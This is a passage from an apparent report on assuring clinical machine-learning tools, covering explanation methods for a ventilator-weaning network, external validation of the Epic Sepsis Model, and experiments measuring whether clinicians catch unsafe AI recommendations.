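The second example describes a believable recovery. In the first and third, the woman has passed a breathing trial but still receives pure oxygen and takes no breaths of her own, and the network classifies her as ready for extubation. Such a patient is very unlikely to exist, but a record like this could exist if someone entered a trial result for the wrong patient. The network's output would then support a dangerous extubation.

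### Where the explanations enter the safety argument

The top claim in the 2022 safety case is that the model meets the timeliness requirement. Jia and colleagues argue for it stage by stage, from the data to verification and validation, and use explanations in three places.

The team had to decide whether the training data should include patients whose extubation had failed. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient for whom only the network trained without them was right. For this patient, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one case would change if a training example counted slightly more. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were failed extubations, and the team left this group out. This is a sensible use of influence functions, but one test patient is little evidence for a decision that affects every prediction.

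Feature importance supports the claim that the model relies on valid clinical associations. The five inputs with the highest average importance across the dataset were the sedation score, the oxygen supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age had importance close to zero. The team compared this ranking with a published weaning checklist and consulted clinicians, who could judge the ranking without understanding the network.

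Even if the ranking of inputs looks clinically reasonable, the network's predictions may partly reflect what clinicians have already decided. Clinicians choose the ventilator mode and decide when to attempt a breathing trial, often because they already think the patient is nearly ready. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in models that identify people who have had a heart attack. Removing two inputs that usually follow a diagnosis of heart disease cut the AUC of all ten models by about 0.05. One of the two was a record of angina, which a cardiologist would probably have accepted as an important input.

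The counterfactuals support the claim that the model is robust. Each one changed at least five inputs, from which Jia and colleagues infer that no single wrong input would flip this patient's prediction. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough and mark the claim as needing further development. Even for her, fewer than five changes may be enough to flip the prediction. The second example changed her arterial oxygen pressure from 124 to 118, but changing it back moved the prediction only from 0.168 to 0.169. If the small changes in the third example matter as little, three changes would flip the prediction. A better test would be to change each input in turn, and then each pair, for every test patient.

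Both methods could also help at the bedside, although nobody had used the network there. In her thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, Jia (2021) suggests that a doctor could use the importance scores to judge one prediction and the counterfactuals to plan what has to happen before extubation. The doctor would need to treat the counterfactuals with care, because a change that alters the prediction may not make the patient better. Turning the lung pressure down from 10 to 5 takes a few seconds and could bring the output closer to "ready" without improving the patient's lungs.

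Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in safety assurance but cannot assure safety by themselves. They also want clinical trials and conventional software checks before anyone uses the network on patients.

### Are the explanations true to the model?

Jia and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued that explanations computed after the fact "must be wrong", since a completely faithful one could replace the model. This does not rule out every use of them, because an incomplete explanation can still be useful, as a map is. But people who rely on these explanations in a safety case need to know how large the errors are, and recent studies have tried to measure them.

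Most of these studies test two popular methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to the network's answers. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs according to what each adds in combination with the others. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied both to a "glass-box" model, which shows exactly how important each input is, trained on a survey of 442,067 Americans. LIME's ranking had a Kendall correlation of about 0.63 with the true one, meaning it put roughly 19 per cent of pairs of inputs in the wrong order. Judging by the reported overlap, about six of LIME's top ten inputs were in the true top ten, which is slightly better than the paper's description of "roughly half" wrong. A version of SHAP reached a correlation of 0.87 after 500 samples.

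LIME can also give different explanations for the same patient because it alters the copies at random. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes running it 20 times for each case, which reduces the random variation but does not help if the simple model fits badly. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the fit had a median R² of 0.545, so the simple model missed nearly half of the variation in the original model's predictions around a typical case. SHAP's scores added up to the prediction almost exactly, but SHAP is designed to make them do so, and the match is not evidence that the scores are stable. The same applies to DeepLIFT's total of 0.80.

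*SMILE* (2026) reports a test on medical images that kept only the regions an explanation had marked as important. On one set of CT scans, the model's confidence in its answer fell by 36 per cent with LIME and 48 per cent with SHAP. It still fell by 30 per cent with the paper's proposed method, which builds explanations into the model. Some of the fall may come from the test itself, because a scan with most of its area removed is unlike anything the model was trained on.

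Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites research in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, but argues that many of these comparisons are unfair because the methods calculate different quantities. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it is less helpful to a doctor, who sees one ranking and can't tell that another reference patient would have produced a different one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites a result that is harder to excuse, in which SHAP's scores changed when researchers retrained the same type of model from a different random start.

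None of these studies tested DeepLIFT on the weaning network, so its explanations may be better or worse there. Neither weaning paper reports whether the importance scores stay similar when the network is retrained or the reference patient is changed, though both checks would take little effort.

A faithful explanation can still persuade a doctor without helping them judge whether the advice is right. If the network wrongly advised keeping the woman on the ventilator, it could still list high oxygen and high airway pressure as its reasons, which would sound just as sensible. The 2022 paper favors feature importance partly because clinicians have asked for it, citing *What Clinicians Want* (2019), a pilot study with ten clinical stakeholders. Their preference does not show that they make better decisions with it, and whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice has to be tested in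 experiments.

### An interpretable model, or validation alone

Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly. Jia and colleagues agree that such a model is preferable if it performs as well, but they chose the neural network because its AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs.

That gap may be partly an artefact. In the 2021 results, the AUC of each of the five other models is within a point of its recall (0.77 and 77 per cent for the random forest, for example), while the neural network has 0.94 and 86 per cent. An AUC calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities always equals the average recall of the two classes. The team may therefore have scored the other models on yes-or-no answers, which discards useful information. Logistic regression had a recall of 84 per cent, only two points below the network. The 2022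 paper reports new figures for several models, but the one for logistic regression barely changed. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found no meaningful loss of performance, with an AUC of 0.843 for their glass-box model and 0.844 for the best of the other nine. Their survey data are simpler than hourly ventilator data, so the weaning team would need to repeat its own comparison.

Others doubt that a model needs to be understandable at all. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), about a deep-learning tool for sepsis, questions whether clinicians have the technical expertise to examine a model through its explanations. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. On this view, a hospital should ask for rigorous validation and treat explanations as optional.

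Validation is better grounds for trust than an explanation, because it measures what happens to patients. A reassuring explanation adds little, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 95 per cent of sound models produce a sensible ranking of inputs, and so do 70 per cent of flawed ones. If a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed, a sensible ranking raises the probability that it is sound from 50 to only 58 per cent, whereas an absurd ranking lowers it to 14 per cent. Explanations are therefore much more useful for detecting a flawed model than for confirming a sound one, and a safety case that cites them only as support uses them for the purpose they serve less well.

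Counterfactual explanations can also suggest what to validate. The first and third suggest giving the network records with a passed breathing trial, pure oxygen and no spontaneous breaths, and counting how often it recommends extubation. Average accuracy would not have shown the need for this test. A conventional rule could then block the recommendation for that combination.

The weaning network still lacks external validation, which means testing on patients from a hospital or period not used to build it. *Limitations of Retrospective Machine Learning Models for Predicting Tracheostomy After Cardiac Surgery* warns that models of a related outcome, the need for a surgical airway, tend to do well on their developers' data but will probably fail elsewhere, and it calls for a prospective study in several hospitals. For weaning, such a study would have to include failed extubations and count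 how many patients needed the tube back after the network had classified them as ready. If the network ran silently, with its output hidden from the doctors, that count would cover only patients whom the doctors also chose to extubate. If the network classified a patient as ready a day before the doctors did, only a trial in which staff acted on its output could show whether it was right.

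## A sepsis alarm that did worse in hospitals than its developer reported

Hundreds of hospitals in the United States began using the Epic Sepsis Model without external validation, which the weaning network also still lacks. Independent researchers later published a large test in 2021 and found that the model was much worse at identifying septic patients than its developer had reported.

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. The first version is a logistic regression whose inputs include antibiotics.

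The model spread with the record software, which serves 54 per cent of patients in the United States according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Hospitals also had reason to want an alarm because federal agencies judge them on sepsis and treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening for it. Wong, Currey and colleagues note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that hospitals commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

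### One thousand admissions at Michigan

Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The University of Michigan's hospital was not among them, so data from its patients could be used to test the model independently. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

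The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, so the model ranked 37 per cent of pairs of septic and non-septic patients the wrong way round. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6. Per 1,000 admissions, the study's counts work out as follows (rounded):

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 |
| No alarm | 44 | 774 |

The alarm caught a third of the septic patients and gave about seven false alarms for each true one. The absence of an alert did little to rule out sepsis, since patients without one still had a 5.4 per cent chance of it, compared with 6.6 per cent for all patients.

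Of the 22 patients the alarm correctly flagged, 17 received antibiotics in time, which the study defined as before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The alarm might therefore have changed the treatment of only the other five. Of the 44 patients it missed, about 60 per cent still got timely antibiotics, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Altogether, about 22 patients in every 1,000 were treated late, and the alarm flagged five of them. The study can't show how many of those five a prompt response would have helped.

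### Where the difference came from

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal agencies. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered its definition less useful to hospitals and patients.

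The choice of sepsis definition alone can change the model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and the same scores from the model's second version. Under one definition, there were 2,366 cases of sepsis, and under another there were 5,832. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, so a developer could raise the reported AUC by as much as 0.09 without changing the model.

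The timing of the predictions matters even more. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the model's score rises at 12:20 because of the order, and the patient meets the formal criteria at one o'clock. An evaluation that counts every prediction made before the patient meets the criteria treats this as a successful early warning, though the doctor learned nothing from it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. In 85 per cent of the septic cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

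| Predictions included | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance, but the evaluation method may exaggerate the drop. Each stay is scored by the highest value recorded in the period under study. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, which allows about 15 scores, while a typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and could have more than 250. Even random scores would tend to reach a higher maximum over the longer stay. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple model that used no information about clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.06 more,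 and this difference is better evidence than the full drop that the model relied partly on clinicians' orders.

The alarm had a similar problem in emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version in two county departments and found that half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis began.

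Patients also differ between hospitals. Engineers call it distribution shift when the cases a model is used on differ from those in its training data. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A very sick patient without sepsis can look much like one with it. Conversely, including people who are obviously well can raise the AUC. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68 per cent of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

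Accurate ranking does not make each alarm more trustworthy, because that also depends on how common sepsis is. If the alarm catches a share s of septic patients and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and a share p of all patients have sepsis, then:

share of alarms that are true = (s × p) ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the second version had an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each site, it flagged 4 per cent of patients without sepsis in Cleveland and 12 per cent in Oregon. But sepsis was less than a third as common in Cleveland, so only 20 per cent of the alarms there were correct, compared with 26 per cent in Oregon.

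Distribution shift can also happen within one hospital over time. Epic trained the first version on records that were at least three years old by the time of its release, and clinical practice, laboratory tests and record-keeping all change. Covid-19 was a more sudden change. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the model ranked patients with and without Covid about equally well but produced very different numbers of alerts for the two groups. Nurses would have noticed this difference, but a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed it.

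### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. This answer is weak, because the team's threshold of 6 lies within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. EHRIntelligence also reported on another study in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and delayed detection.

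Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which the alarm led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* probably describes the same study, a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients. Staff received alerts for 285 patients and gave the other 313 standard care. The trial was small and took place at a single site, but randomisation makes it better evidence of benefit than any AUC. It does not contradict the Michigan results, because even a mediocre alarm can speed up treatment in a busy emergency department if someone responds to it.

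Epic also rebuilt the model. The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system trains it on its own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 2026 on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the first. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

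That is a real improvement, but at Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, the second version would give about 163 false alarms per 1,000 encounters, almost the same as the first version in 2018–2019. It would catch 25 of 41 septic patients, compared with 22 of 66 for the first, although the two studies used different definitions and the later one included emergency visits. The later study also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable then. These patients made up 30 per cent of septic cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce the share caught from 60 to 42 per cent. That would be a little harsh, since an alarm can add little when a patient is already septic on arrival.

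Other evaluations up to 2026 had mixed results. Dutta and colleagues write that the second version lost no significant accuracy when they used only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. But in their results, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which is often an early sign that a doctor is worried. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays and 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The two AUCs suggest that the model can identify patients who will develop sepsis at some point, but is much less able to predict when they will develop it.

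A meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic fairly objected that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. But in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version and 95 were using the second, so the old results still apply to many patients.

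### A system that reported fewer deaths

Accuracy studies do not measure whether an alarm saves lives. The best-known attempt to find out examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) reported on 6,877 septic patients in five hospitals. The system had flagged all of them before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

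The study's strengths are that it followed patients in ordinary care at several hospitals, measured deaths, and excluded cases in which treatment came before the alarm. But it did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response, and clinicians probably respond faster when sepsis is obvious. Suppose, for example, that the alarm has no effect, and that 12 per cent of patients with obvious sepsis die, compared with 20 per cent of those with vague symptoms. If 70 per cent of the patients whose alarms were confirmed quickly have obvious sepsis, but only 30 per cent of the others do, the death rates are 14.4 and 17.6 per cent. That difference of 3.2 points is almost as large as the reported one. Adjustment removes only the part of this bias that comes from recorded differences between patients, and records seldom describe how a patient looked at the bedside.

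Also, all 6,877 patients in the comparison had the alarm, so the study could show at most that responding quickly is better than responding slowly. A hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs to know how patients would do without it, which would require randomising patients, wards or hospitals. The results are still encouraging and are a good reason to run such a trial.

Before-and-after comparisons have a different weakness. Dutta and colleagues describe one in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. That comparison relied on billing codes to identify sepsis, however, and staff looking for sepsis tend to diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

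### Before the alarm goes live

A manufacturer that follows AMLAS will have verified its model before release, but probably not on data from the hospital's own patients. The hospital can test the model on those patients through silent running, in which the model scores them in real time but staff do not see the results. Dutta and colleagues did this in nine hospitals from March to August 2024. They had trained the second version on about 250,000 earlier encounters, and it scored every adult every 15 minutes.

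Silent running tests the whole path from the live record to the score, including late results and missing values that a cleaned research dataset may not contain. It also leaves treatment unchanged, so patients' outcomes are a fair test of the predictions. It can't show how staff will respond to the alerts. It is much easier to arrange before an alarm is in use. The four health systems in the 2026 comparison could not run both versions silently because they already depended on the alerts.

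The hospital could also use the silent results to choose its own threshold. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the second version needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more septic patients.

The right threshold also depends on how many alarms the staff can answer. At a threshold of 9, the model in Dutta and colleagues' study flagged 21 per cent of encounters and caught 82 per cent of the sepsis cases. That is about 250 flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 had sepsis. If a nurse needed ten minutes to assess each one, the hospitals would need about 42 hours of nursing time a day. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, as Wong and colleagues suggest, would stop the same patient from setting off the alarm repeatedly, but it would not make the first alarm more accurate.

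Subgroup checks should use the chosen alert threshold, because it determines who gets an alert. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of Epic's separate pediatric model at eight New York emergency departments. The model caught 36 per cent of septic children overall but only 22 per cent of those who were Black. The study had just 189 cases, so the figure for Black children is imprecise. If 50 of the 189 were Black, the true rate could be from about 13 to 35 per cent. A hospital with such a result has good reason to collect more data before relying on the alarm for Black children.

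The same test shows why a hospital should choose its measures carefully. A child without an alert had a 99 per cent chance of not having sepsis, but that figure was high mainly because only about one child in 900 had sepsis. An alarm that never rang would have scored 99.9 per cent on the same measure.

### Monitoring an alarm that changes treatment

The hospital should decide in advance what results after go-live would lead it to switch the alarm off. Staff who have spent a year building a workflow around an alarm will find reasons to keep it. Dutta and colleagues checked for drift every week for less than six months and found none, but they did not state what result would have made them switch the alarm off.

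A trigger for withdrawal could be simple. Suppose 12 per cent of alarms were true during silent running, and the hospital reviews 400 alarms a month. It expects 48 true ones and could return the model to silent running if it finds fewer than 36. If the alarm is still as good as before, chance alone will set off this trigger about once in three years. If the share of true alarms has halved to 6 per cent, the first monthly review will detect the drop about 99 per cent of the time. The rule should also name the person who must act on it. A second trigger could be a sudden change in the number of alarms per day, which might reveal a broken data feed long before anyone reviews patients' outcomes.

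The first trigger may also go off because the alarm is working. If a nurse responds to an alert and the doctor gives antibiotics early, the patient may never develop the organ failure that defines sepsis. The record then shows an alarm and no sepsis, as it would for a false alarm. In the Michigan figures, 22 of 181 alarms per 1,000 admissions were true. If early treatment prevented sepsis in half of those 22 patients, the record would show 11 true alarms and 170 false ones. The apparent share of true alarms would fall from 12 to 6 per cent, and the hospital would almost certainly withdraw an alarm that was preventing 11 cases of sepsis per 1,000 admissions.

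An alarm can also look more accurate than it is. The definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 counts an infection as suspected when staff order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organ problem is unrelated to infection, the patient may be recorded as having sepsis, and the alarm will appear to have been right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the second version's accuracy. They were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis was as common after the new version was introduced as before. But the rate would also have stayed the same if the alarm had prevented some cases and caused a similar number to be recorded wrongly.

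Retraining the model on these records could worsen its predictions. If patients with a certain pattern of vital signs now do well because the alarm prompts clinicians to give them antibiotics, the updated model may learn to associate the pattern with good outcomes and stop flagging it. The glucose predictor had the same problem with records in which nurses had already cut the insulin.

Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard solution. Doctors can review a sample of charts without knowing which patients had an alarm, and the hospital can track measures that do not depend on the label, such as deaths among all patients admitted with an infection. Neither shows what would have happened without the alarm. To find that out, the hospital has to withhold the alarm from some patients at random, as the trial with 598 patients did. This becomes much harder to justify once there is good evidence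 that the alarm helps.

A hospital the size of Michigan's could run the alarm for one patient in ten without showing the alarms to clinicians. Over ten and a half months, the length of the 2021 study, that group would produce about 700 alarms, of which about 84 would be true. This would be enough to estimate the share of true alarms to within about 2.4 percentage points, and the estimate would not be affected by treatment that the alarm prompted. The group would be far too small to detect a reduction in deaths as small as the one reported for TREWS, so hospitals would have to pool their results to learn whether the alarm saves lives.

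## Whether a supervising clinician catches the software's errors

The sepsis recommender, the weaning predictor and the Epic alarm all leave the decision to a clinician. Many safety cases rely on the argument that, because the software only advises, a clinician will stop a bad recommendation before it harms the patient.

In a bow-tie diagram, the clinician is a barrier between a wrong output and the patient. The safety case for the sepsis recommender relied heavily on this barrier, but neither York analysis measured how often clinicians would stop a bad dose. Until someone does, the barrier should be marked as unproven, as an untested alarm would be.

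*Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that if clinicians work out their own answer for every patient, the software adds little, but if they accept its advice without doing so, they are not checking it. Engineers therefore have to assure the software and the clinician as one system. The choice is not quite that stark, because a doctor can recognise an absurd dose without knowing the best one. Experiments are needed to measure how often doctors recognise such errors.

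### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest test of clinicians as the last barrier against the sepsis recommender's errors. The researchers asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six imaginary patients with sepsis in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The room held a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse.

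Each doctor examined the patient, prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed a recommended dose, and the doctor prescribed again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose automatically.

The researchers had invented the recommendations. For each doctor, four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

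Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76; 95 per cent confidence interval 75 to 91 per cent). The paper's abstract gives a figure of 92 per cent, which also counts cases where doctors let the dose through but asked for a senior opinion. Those doses would be stopped only if a senior doctor were available and caught the error. Requests for help were also a poor sign that a doctor had missed something, since doctors asked for help in about seven of the 13 unsafe cases they did not stop (54 per cent) and in 57 per cent of all the unsafe cases.

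The doctors also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. Some of these refusals probably reflect ordinary disagreement, because the doctors' own first doses for the same patient varied widely.

Counting stopped recommendations misses a subtler effect. Doctors changed their own prescription in 46 per cent of cases after seeing the screen. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of the advice as:

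influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chooses 0.20 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline, sees a recommendation of 0.80 and settles on 0.28 has moved 13% of the way to the recommendation, which gives an influence score of 0.13. This score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But unsafe recommendations were further from the doctors' first choice, so the same score meant a larger change in dose. Noradrenaline doses changed by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. A doctor could therefore reject a recommendation as dangerous and still change the dose because of it.

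Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. With so few doctors, the true rate of switching could be as high as 18 per cent.

The 83 per cent catch rate would probably be lower in a hospital. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made errors easier to catch. The doctors had no other patients waiting, and they knew that the software had never been tested prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, whereas a doctor who had seen months of sensible advice would have less reason to look for a bad dose. But the doctors made only one decision per patient, and on a real ward they could have noticed the effect of a wrong dose and corrected it.

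### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used the recordings to examine whether explanations help doctors spot bad advice. Four explanations appeared beside every recommendation: how much better the software rated the recommended dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the three training examples that had most influenced the recommendation.

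Doctors fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They fixed their gaze on the explanations 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to show whether this difference was real. The doctors did look at the explanations, but there is no good evidence that they used them to detect the errors.

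The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 out of 4 on average. Their ratings of the four types of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at each one, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask clinicians which explanations help them. Festor and colleagues also found that doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. This suggests that they recognised the dose as extreme from their own knowledge. Relying on that knowledge would work less well for a dose that is wrong for one patient but normal for most others.

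### Believable errors in diagnosis

Experiments on diagnosis have tested errors of this more believable kind. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases with chest X-rays to 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to have caused it. They were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

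| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have slightly increased the loss or reversed more than half of it. Even in the better case, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no model.

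If a share b of patients receive biased predictions without explanations, then on these figures the average change in accuracy is 2.9 × (1 − b) − 11.3 × b, which becomes a loss when b exceeds about 20 per cent. A hospital could therefore see better diagnosis overall while one patient in ten received systematically wrong advice, and if those patients all belonged to the same group, that group would bear the whole loss in accuracy.

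Mammogram readers were more easily misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, from a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

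These results may differ from the 83 per cent in the sepsis simulation because the unsafe sepsis doses were extreme by design and the doctors had already chosen a dose of their own. The difficulty of checking the answer may also matter, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. That is a concern for sepsis dosing because there is no agreed correct dose to check against.

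### Language models and trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

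Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given three altered recommendations among the six scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three unaltered recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the difference on the three altered cases was about 28 points.

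ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters less here because the researchers planted the errors. The trial measured how doctors respond to wrong advice, and a newer model with a better record might make them less cautious. Every doctor had received 20 hours of training, so the trial could not show whether the training helped, only that it did not solve the problem.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial that compared notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes written by doctors who did not. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets, which the paper calls compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but nobody planted errors in the trial, so it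 provides little evidence about what the doctors would have done with wrong advice.

### Correct alerts that made little difference

A supervising clinician can also fail by disregarding software that is right. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen work with a program that analyses each call and estimates the probability of cardiac arrest every second. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the program from September 2018 to December 2019. When the program indicated a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

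The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of them with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the program was about 20 seconds faster. They missed 22 arrests while a correct alert was on the screen.

The trial does not rule out a useful benefit. Based on the reported counts, recognition with the alert could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better than without it. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial's size around an improvement of 10 points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points.

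The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to show one, 2,122 were not cardiac arrests, so more than four in five were false alarms. The program also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac arrest response, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Because cardiac arrest kills so quickly, this might be worthwhile for a service with spare ambulances but not for one without them.

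The program was also unavailable for about a quarter of the calls received during the trial. A service that relied on it would still need dispatchers who could recognise a cardiac arrest without help.

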